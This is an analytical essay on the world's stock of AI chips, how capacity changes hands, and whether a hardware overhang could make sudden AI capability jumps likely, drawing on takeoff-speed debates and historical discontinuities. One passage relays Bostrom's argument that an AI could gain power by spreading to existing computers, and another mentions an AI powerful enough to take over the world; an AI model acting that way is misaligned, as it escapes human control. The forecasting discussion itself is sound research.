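Rental prices rose as well, by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One-year rentals had cost a little over $2 an hour during 2024. These prices come from different kinds of contract, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a four-year-old chip would normally have become much cheaper.

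Companies have also reserved capacity years ahead. 中财网's *北美云厂商AI算力供不应求 业绩高能见度支撑估值* (2026), a Chinese financial report, says Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses have more than $1.1 trillion in unfilled orders, some for 2029. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) says Wall Street analysts trimmed their forecasts of AI spending in November, yet companies that rent out chips still reported customers lined up for years.

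Chips can be scarce while traffic is modest if most of them are doing something other than answering questions with a mid-sized model. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 for research and training. The leading models are also probably larger than Kimi, since OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, although part of that is profit. Providers also need enough chips for the busiest hours, so some chips have less to do at night. Apart from those quiet hours and the chips still waiting to be installed, there is little sign of a large idle reserve, so a new method would mostly have to displace work that somebody already pays for.

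### How capacity changes hands

The best recent example is Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI built for its Grok models. It held about 230,000 Nvidia chips, with the computing power of 276,000 H100s, or between 1 and 2 percent of the world's operating capacity. SpaceX acquired it along with xAI in February 2026.

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole site and expected to have the chips within the month. Tom Brown, an Anthropic founder, said Claude would start running there "in the next few days", Techopedia reported. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled its five-hour usage limits for programmers. According to The Decoder, the smallest business customers could send its most capable models 500,000 tokens a minute, up from 30,000. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it brought the capacity online, so the full handover apparently took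 at most about two months.

Several circumstances made this unusually easy. The building was finished and had power, Claude already ran on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic wanted the site at least partly to serve subscribers. SpaceX also had less use for the site than the chip count suggests. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. An ageing network and a mixture of chip generations added to the difficulty. Anthropic could still use the chips to run Claude for subscribers, even though they were awkward for training Grok.

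The first contract also covered part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 and set a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers if the deal ended. The companies have since expanded the arrangement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared both companies' filings and found that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, probably in December. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other.

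A short notice period lets a higher bidder take over the chips. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and charge Anthropic two or three times as much. Elon Musk replied that the clause applies to both sides, so SpaceX would lose income if computing became cheap (IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)). The owner's own projects also compete with outside bids. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting out computing and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

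Most capacity is harder to move. Five-year contracts are typical, according to SemiAnalysis, and a developer that wants somebody else's chips may have to buy out the contract. The customer can usually decide what to run on the chips, so long contracts slow movement between companies much more than movement between uses inside one company. But a developer may not control the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models on their own platforms, in which case it couldn't reassign them to research.

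Renting at short notice is also expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, roughly three times the $1.30 to $1.60 typical of long contracts in August 2025. At that price, renting a tenth of the capacity running at the end of 2026 would cost about $165 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, and renting so much at once would push the price up further. Investors would want to see strong results before paying for it, so a developer would probably have to show that a new method works on chips it already controls first.

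### Why chips can't always work together

Chips that run separate copies of a model or separate small experiments don't need fast connections between sites, but those in a large training run do. Each chip processes part of the data, and the chips must combine their results before the next step. They repeat this many times, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle each time.

The simplest solution is to put all the chips in one place, so the size of the largest site is an important limit. Epoch AI found that the largest site had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 (Colossus 1) and 760,000 in May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio). This maximum has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Because the trend rests on ten data points, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, and it isn't clear that the largest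 site is growing faster than the world total.

Colossus 2 probably became the largest AI data centre in the summer of 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, around 4 percent of the capacity then operating worldwide. It would do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic. This is about eight times what the Grok 4 training run used, but only a fiftieth of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thinks one run could reach by 2030. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more each should follow around the end of that year.

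Most capacity is in much smaller pieces. Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, and 13 of its operating sites appear in Epoch AI's list for May 2026. Together they held about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but the largest had only 310,000 and the smallest 47,000. Google would have to link the sites to use them all for one run. Distance matters less for the three sites in the Omaha area, which together held about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

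Developers have trained models across several linked campuses, but according to Epoch AI this is still uncommon, and nobody has shown it at the scale of the largest runs. SpaceX's trouble in Memphis suggests that even ten miles between sites can be a problem when the network wasn't designed for this. Better links, or training methods in which the chips communicate less often, would ease the limit. If a new method benefited from larger runs, developers would have a strong incentive to work on both, and ten years is a long time for such engineering.

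The chips can also be unsuitable. Nvidia's H20, for example, works well for generating answers, but its arithmetic is too slow for it to be good for training. When chips of different generations work together, the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones unless somebody divides the work carefully. A method that needs a different kind of calculation might run badly on all of today's chips, which are optimised for current models.

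These limits make it hard for one run to use a large share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training through 2030 assumed that a single run could use 10 to 40 percent of capacity. No company was close to doing that at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 11 percent, the most of the five leading developers, but it was using about half of those chips to serve customers. The assumption could become realistic by 2030 if the leading developers keep increasing their share and have enough chips in one place or connected by good links.

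In 2036, a run of that relative size, using 10 percent of the world's chips for 100 days, would do about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP if spending is frozen from 2026, and about 7 × 10³⁰ if growth slows after 2030. Those are roughly 1,200 and 15,000 times the compute of the Grok 4 run.

### What could move in weeks, months and years

A leading developer could redirect its research chips within weeks, since it would only have to stop its own experiments. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development, between 5 and 6 percent of the world's operating capacity. If all of them could work together, they could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 16 days. The company could free more chips by tightening its customers' usage limits, but would lose revenue and goodwill. A method that changed only how finished models run, without new training, could spread even faster, because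 a software update could bring it to the chips that serve customers.

Over several months, a developer could rent whole sites, as Anthropic did, and take over capacity when other customers' notice periods end. New chips would be the larger source of capacity. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old, so a developer that secured a good part of the new supply could switch quickly without displacing existing work. That share falls as growth slows, to about a third if the stock grows 1.5-fold a year and about 24 percent in 2036 if spending stays frozen from 2026. The world's capacity would therefore become less flexible even as it grew. Advance orders also reduce how much of the new supply is open to a newcomer.

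Other changes would take years. Five-year contracts would have to expire or be bought out. Building a new data centre takes one to three years. Chips for an unfamiliar kind of calculation would need a new design and then a place in the factories' schedules. Some owners might not switch at all, because their chips already earn so much in their present use. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business that earns over $200 billion a year, and Meta would give up the chips that run them only if it expected to earn more from a new method.

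Even the capacity that developers could reassign within weeks would be very large by 2036. If spending were frozen, a developer that could freely reassign 5 percent of the installed stock would have about 95 million H100-equivalents to redirect, nearly twice as many as all companies will have sold by the end of 2026.

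## Does a large stock of hardware make sudden jumps more likely?

Forecasters who expect sudden jumps point to a possible hardware overhang, in which far more hardware exists than a new AI method needs when somebody finds it, so use of the method can expand at once. The argument dates from around 2010, long before large language models. Its original conclusion was that the later human-level AI arrives, the more sudden its effects will be.

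### Where the idea comes from

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a prediction by several prominent AI researchers that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, that human-level software would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics mostly attacked the second step, because people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to write the software.

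In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the work, Sandberg (2010) described the link between hardware and AI performance as real but weak in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. One explanation was that AI depends on rare inventions that researchers can't speed up much by working in parallel. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

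Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much spare hardware there would be when the first human-level AI appeared. If hardware is the bottleneck, developers will build that AI as soon as the largest computer they can afford can run it. Little capacity will be left for more copies, and the AI's power will grow only as fast as the hardware does. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving for years after they have become fast enough. Once somebody writes the software, it can almost immediately run in many copies, or in faster or larger versions. The transition would therefore be gradual if human-level AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late. They thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

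Salamon (2011) applied the same reasoning to speed. If software is the bottleneck, the hardware available by the time the software is ready may run AI much faster than a human thinks. Nick Bostrom brought the term to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an overhang shortens the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because an AI can gain power by spreading to computers that already exist.

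AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page from a group that studies the future of AI, adds the condition that the hardware's owners must be able to divert it to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. If the software instead arrives while the necessary hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

Today's models take far more computation to train than to run, so even an early, hardware-limited AI could be run in large numbers as soon as it is trained. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs chips that together do about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. If one copy of the finished model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same chips could run 2.3 million copies the day after training ends. This undermines one part of the 2010 argument, which assumed that a developer with barely enough hardware for the first human-level AI could not run a second copy.

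### What people mean by an overhang

The term has since picked up several meanings, and the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends avoiding it or defining it every time. When its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless, since a very small computer might be enough with perfect methods. Whether the hardware is enough depends on which methods people have found.

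The post suggests defining an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter would rather use the term for the possibility that a few easily found ideas would let people build general AI with much less computation than today's largest runs use. The comments also describe an overhang that starts only after general AI exists. The first such system will probably use its hardware inefficiently, and better algorithms could then make it much more intelligent without new chips.

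There can be an overhang under one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose one training run already uses every AI chip in existence. Nobody can make it larger, so there is no overhang in the post's sense. But when the run ends, its chips can run an enormous number of copies of the trained model, which is an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. Two simple models treat these possibilities separately.

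### How many copies could run on the first day?

The first model is a division:

copies at arrival = speed of the available hardware ÷ speed that one copy needs

The AI chips operating at the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If one copy of a new AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, those chips could run 1.6 million copies on the first day. If spending stayed flat for ten years, the stock would grow 35-fold and could run 56 million.

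Those figures use peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation, with the chips expected to be running at each date, the model gives:

| Speed one copy needs | End of 2026 | End of 2036, frozen spending | End of 2036, slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17 million | 700 million | 8.5 billion |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1.7 million | 70 million | 850 million |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 17,000 | 700,000 | 8.5 million |

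No developer would have all of these chips. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a developer with 5 percent of the chips could run about 84,000 copies at the end of 2026 and, if spending is frozen, 3.5 million in 2036.

The number of copies depends just as much on software. If methods improve threefold a year, a little over three years of that progress would match ten years of hardware growth with spending held flat.

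In this model, the amount of hardware determines how much work the AI can do once the software exists, but not whether or when anybody finds that software. However, Sandberg's point about researchers also applies to copies of an AI. A million copies can't finish a chain of experiments a million times faster if each experiment has to wait for the one before. The copies would have a more immediate effect on work that splits easily, such as answering customers or checking software for security flaws.

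### How much larger could one training run become?

A developer could also use the extra chips to train one larger model. The most that redirecting hardware can add is:

largest possible increase = operations available ÷ operations in the largest run so far

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chips operating at the end of 2025 could do 2 × 10²⁹ a year, so the limit on a jump in training compute was a factor of about 400. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cuts the factor to about 200 on the 2025 hardware. But the hardware has grown too, and at the end of 2026 the world's chips can do about 5.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, about 530 times the GPT-6 Astra run.

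Nobody could spend a year's worth of the world's operations suddenly. If the new run has to finish in 100 days, these are the possible increases:

| Chips used for 100 days | FLOP | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Equivalent growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the world | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 145 times | 3.1 years |
| 10 percent of them | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 15 times | 1.7 years |
| Colossus 2, probably the largest site | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 times | 0.9 years |

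The last column uses the recent growth of frontier training runs. A developer that took over every AI chip on Earth would be only about three years ahead of that trend, and one that used the largest single site would be less than a year ahead.

Larger training runs are already using up part of the remaining room. Elon Musk disclosed in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion weights and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese report. The 6-trillion-weight model has twice as many weights as the base model of Grok 4. If its training data also doubled, training it would take about four times as much computation as Grok 4, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All the world's chips could do only about 70 times that much computation in 100 days.

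In this model, a large stock leaves room for a jump only if training runs have used a small share of it. If the stock and the largest run both become 100 times larger, the possible increase stays the same. The largest runs have been growing faster than the stock, so if both trends continued, the possible increase would shrink from a factor of 145 to about 5 in five years.

If training runs grew more slowly, a sudden jump in their size would equal more years of growth. A fifteenfold increase equals 1.7 years of growth when runs grow fivefold a year, but almost seven years when they grow only 1.5-fold. If growth slows, a developer that suddenly trained a model on 10 percent of the world's chips in 2036 might therefore surprise people more than one that did so today, even if the multiple were the same.

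Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, guesses that training AI able to do all cognitive work needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20 percent of it. If that is right, better methods would still have to supply a factor of about 70 even if every chip were redirected, which would take nearly four years if methods improved threefold a year. A sudden jump from 20 percent to all cognitive work would therefore require an unusually good new method as well as the hardware.

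### When hardware is the scarce input

Developers have strong reasons to make their runs as large as they can without waiting for a breakthrough. Today they compete for chips, pay high rents for old ones and limit how much their customers can use. If extra computation reliably improves a model, a developer that can get more chips will use them, and capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with the supply of chips.

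In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, made the best-known general argument for continuous progress. He expects that before anybody builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. He thinks the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. He defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with around 3 percent now.

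The argument about investment applies most directly to hardware. Christiano argues that if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI powerful enough to take over the world, someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much six months earlier. That would have bought a merely transformative AI and six months of enormous profits. For the same reason, developers are unlikely to leave a large gap between the training runs they do and the ones they could do, provided they know that a larger run would be profitable.

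In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers the article section by section. He accepts that a slightly worse version of most inventions exists beforehand, but denies that its effect must be only slightly smaller, because a predecessor can have 19 of the 20 necessary ideas and achieve almost nothing. He compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations, but a tiny change in the design can raise the average to 1.001, and the reaction then grows about 22,000-fold in the same number of generations.

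Yudkowsky also uses hardware in his counterexample. He suggests that once researchers have a working artificial brain, they can make one 100 times as large by using 100 times as many GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI), and can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. Whether they could do so depends on how much computation the first working system took. If it took as much as GPT-6 Astra, a run 100 times as large would take more than two-thirds of the world's AI chips for 100 days. If it took a thousandth as much, a single leading developer could easily do the larger run.

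Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether the breakthrough comes from a new idea or from spending more on a known method. Christiano's investors can close the gap only for a method they already know works. They can't invest half as much six months earlier in an idea nobody has had, and they may not invest at all in one that looks worthless until its last piece is in place.

### Jumps in past technologies

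The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often progress departs suddenly from its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial discontinuities and those of at least 100 years as large ones. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

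| | All discontinuities over ten years | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, since one invention can affect several trends. Ten of those events produced the large and robust jumps. AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the counts are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12. Its guess is that a more thorough investigation would confirm about four of these as large and robust, and even four might be too many.

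AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, which implies about a 1 percent chance for a given trend over ten years. But AI has many measures of progress, and if 100 of them moved independently and each had that chance, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be about 63 percent. A jump somewhere is much more likely than a jump in a particular ability chosen in advance. Real measures of AI don't move independently, though, and the 1 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary trends.

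Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a very high bar for AI, because AI moves so fast. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the previous trend, assuming steady linear or exponential growth. A training run five times as large as the last record is only one year ahead of trend. The low historical rate of century-long jumps is therefore weak evidence against an AI jump of three or four years, which could still be very disruptive.

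The causes of the ten events are more useful than the counts. Ships had been getting gradually faster for decades when aeroplanes appeared in 1903. Planes also improved gradually, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Gradual progress in range had led to a sudden jump in crossing speed. A hardware overhang would work similarly if computation accumulated for years and one missing idea then made it useful for a new task.

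A jump of this kind can sometimes be predicted. A missile has to travel extremely fast to coast across the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted a sudden jump in how fast weapons could be delivered. Forecasters could do the same for AI if they knew which threshold to watch.

Nuclear weapons come closest to the software-limited case, because the resources to build them existed before the idea did. The weapons therefore came soon after the idea. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, for their weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. By the time physicists discovered that such weapons were possible, a huge effort to build them was already worthwhile, and the United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on it.

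Resources alone can also break a record, as they did with the Great Eastern, but with less lasting effect. Its owners never filled its holds, it ran at a loss for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A single enormous training run could turn out the same way if the extra computation brought little that customers wanted.

The survey also offers some support for Christiano's view that progress is steadiest on whatever people are directly trying to improve. Trends in individual features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 discontinuities on average, while the other trends had 0.7. Overall performance, which engineers usually care about more, tended to progress more smoothly than single features. But people are also less likely to forecast an ability that nobody is aiming for, so smooth progress on the main measures doesn't rule out unforeseen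 capabilities.

Grace notes that the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years' progress. Two trends are too few to settle much, and the image recognition data covered only a couple of years. She also found that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts considers the default chance of a large discontinuity quite low. It isn't convinced by the arguments that general AI would be an exception, but it considers the question open.

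### How a new method changes what the stock is worth

We can infer little from the present shortage of chips about how much hardware a different AI method would need. Even if chips are scarce for every known method, the existing stock could be more than enough for one that nobody has found yet.

How far a new method can be scaled up depends on the size of the experiment in which it first worked, which may be far smaller than the largest run. Suppose a team discovers a method with a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime of learning. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could do a run almost 4,000 times as large. In 2036, 10 percent of the world's chips could do a run 600,000 times as large as the original with frozen spending, or 7 million times as large with a slowdown after 2030.

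In this case a larger stock of hardware makes a larger jump possible, assuming that the experiments that produce discoveries stay the same size as the stock grows. If research teams have 35 times as much hardware in 2036 and make their discoveries in experiments that are 35 times larger, the factor by which they can scale up a discovery doesn't change. The method also has to keep improving with scale, and many ideas that work in small experiments stop helping in large ones. Developers would normally test a promising method at several intermediate sizes before committing a whole data centre to it. Each test might take only weeks, so progress could pass through these intermediate steps and still cover several years of the old trend in one year.

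AI itself could also improve the methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers the possibility that AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software alone, including better network designs, training methods and data. Progress would then not have to wait for the slow construction of factories and power stations, although the AI systems doing the research would still need computation for their experiments.

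A standard formula from economics shows how much that need could matter. Let *R* be the research labour and *C* the computation for experiments, both set to 1 today:

pace of progress = (½*R*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the pace, however plentiful the other is. With ρ at −0.2 and unlimited researchers, the first term disappears and the pace becomes 32 × *C*. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts this limit at about 30 times the current pace, even with superintelligent researchers.

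At thirty times the current pace, one month would bring two and a half years of algorithmic progress, or about a sixteenfold gain if methods normally improve threefold a year. Because the limit is proportional to *C*, a developer with twice as much computation for experiments could progress up to twice as fast. If progress becomes this automated, the stock of hardware would affect how large a jump can be through both the pace of research and the size of training runs. But the value of ρ is uncertain, and good ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

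### What a larger stock would change

More hardware makes a jump more likely if researchers can find the new method only in large experiments, or if an ability appears only above a training size that nobody has yet tried. In the first case, more hardware also tends to make the discovery happen earlier, when there is less hardware to exploit it. In the slowdown scenario, a discovery at the end of 2030 instead of 2036 would have about an eleventh as much hardware available to use it.

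If the discovery depends on an insight that more experiments don't speed up, the stock of hardware has little effect on the probability of a jump and a larger effect on its size. This is the case Shulman and Sandberg described. Their case also requires that the new method run well on existing chips, keep improving with more computation, and at first need much less computation than a developer can gather. If any of these conditions fails, most of the stock won't help make the new AI more capable, at least until somebody designs new chips or a more scalable version of the method.

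The claim that a large stock of hardware affects how fast an advance spreads requires weaker assumptions than the claim that it makes sudden jumps more likely. Once a model is trained, its developer can run more copies on any suitable chips it controls or rents. A decade of hardware growth would let a new ability reach many more users in its first weeks, even if the ability had developed gradually and arrived when forecasters expected it.

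## Have past surprises come from more computation?

AI has surprised forecasters often enough in recent years that we can test the argument against actual cases. A surprise may have come from one unusually large training run, from a large total stock of chips that allowed many experiments, or from a better method that needed little extra hardware. Most cases involve a mixture of these, in widely varying proportions.

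### Abilities that seemed to appear at a certain size

For a few years, the best evidence that computation alone produces surprises was that language models seemed to acquire some skills all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of these abilities, which it calls emergent because smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP scored close to zero, and larger versions did far better.

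In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for a near miss. One counts an answer as correct only if every character is right, and the other only if the model gives the highest probability to the correct option on a list.

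An invented example shows how such a score turns steady progress into a jump. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, its chance of getting each digit right doesn't depend on the others, and ten times as much training computation halves the share of wrong digits:

| Training computation | Digits right | Ten-digit answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
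| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

The last column is the middle one raised to the tenth power. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one probably would too. The third would get about 11 right, and researchers who looked only at whole answers would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the improvement became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

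The jump still matters to users, since nobody would do their accounts with a calculator that gets 80 percent of the digits right. The finer score is mainly useful to researchers as a warning, and only if they already know which ability to measure. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company, before training GPT-4, successfully predicted its pass rate on part of a programming test from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computation.

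Later work suggested that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. On several tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. A developer can lower the loss with a larger run or a better method, so these thresholds don't correspond to a fixed amount of computation.

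Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a little extra training on a task makes the ability to do it appear in smaller models. This let them predict the ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation. When the computation used in training runs grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' notice.

These early abilities are still the clearest case of larger single runs producing new skills, and researchers mostly noticed them only afterwards. But the runs were tiny by today's standards, since the AI chips running at the end of 2026 together do 2 × 10²² FLOP in just over a second. Any ability that needs only that much computation and a known method has probably already appeared.

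### The reasoning models of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers make one by giving a trained language model problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, and o1 solved 74 percent.

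OpenAI didn't say how much computation this took, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did for R1, a similar model from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025) reports about 147,000 chip-hours for the reasoning work, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to train the underlying language model. An early version's score on the same competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent during this training. The newsletter Transformer similarly reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that, for a time, reasoning offered gains across the industry comparable to those from larger runs at "a tiny fraction of the cost".

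Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published figures that separate the two sources of improvement. They appear in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these values for four OpenAI models:

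| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 came from a much larger pretraining run and gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic obtained the scores under different test conditions, so a difference of a few points may mean little. It is harder to attribute a 22-point gain to test conditions.

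On Epoch AI's public index, models without step-by-step reasoning improve by about 6 points a year. If the two versions of the index have similar scales, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years at that rate. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, so this is a capability jump by most standards.

Overall progress has sped up too, with the best score on the public index growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. The change came five months before o1-preview's release, but its date is imprecise because it was estimated from so few leading models. In a wider comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

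Forecasters had some warning, because *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) had already described how a model can make up for less training by doing more computation for each answer. But forecasts that simply extended the trend of early 2024 have been too low ever since.

The surprise came from a better method and needed few extra chips, but it did depend on earlier large training runs. DeepSeek first tried the same kind of training on much smaller language models and got no meaningful improvement on competition problems. The method worked once the underlying model was good enough, and by 2024 several companies already had such models. The resource that had built up before this discovery was trained models more than idle hardware.

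### How far better methods depend on scale

Several researchers have tried to measure the combined effect of all improvements in method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time, so they could compare models that never took the same test. They found that the training computation needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, so a result that needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year needed about 10²⁵ the next.

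Better methods and the fivefold yearly growth of frontier training runs together multiply effective compute by 30 a year. Better methods contribute 53 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. This split treats the two sources of growth as independent, which they may not be.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They measured the effect of important inventions by removing them one at a time from small models, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Inventions they found in other studies added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

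They found much of it by repeating the comparison at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the network design it replaced, grew as they increased the computation. Extended to the size of frontier models, their results explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on this work and adds one other big correction, from 2022, when researchers realized they had been dividing their computation badly between model size and the amount of training data.

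If a method becomes more useful with scale, it is somewhat arbitrary to credit the gain to either the method or the hardware. This supports the argument that having more chips would help researchers find new methods in the 2030s.

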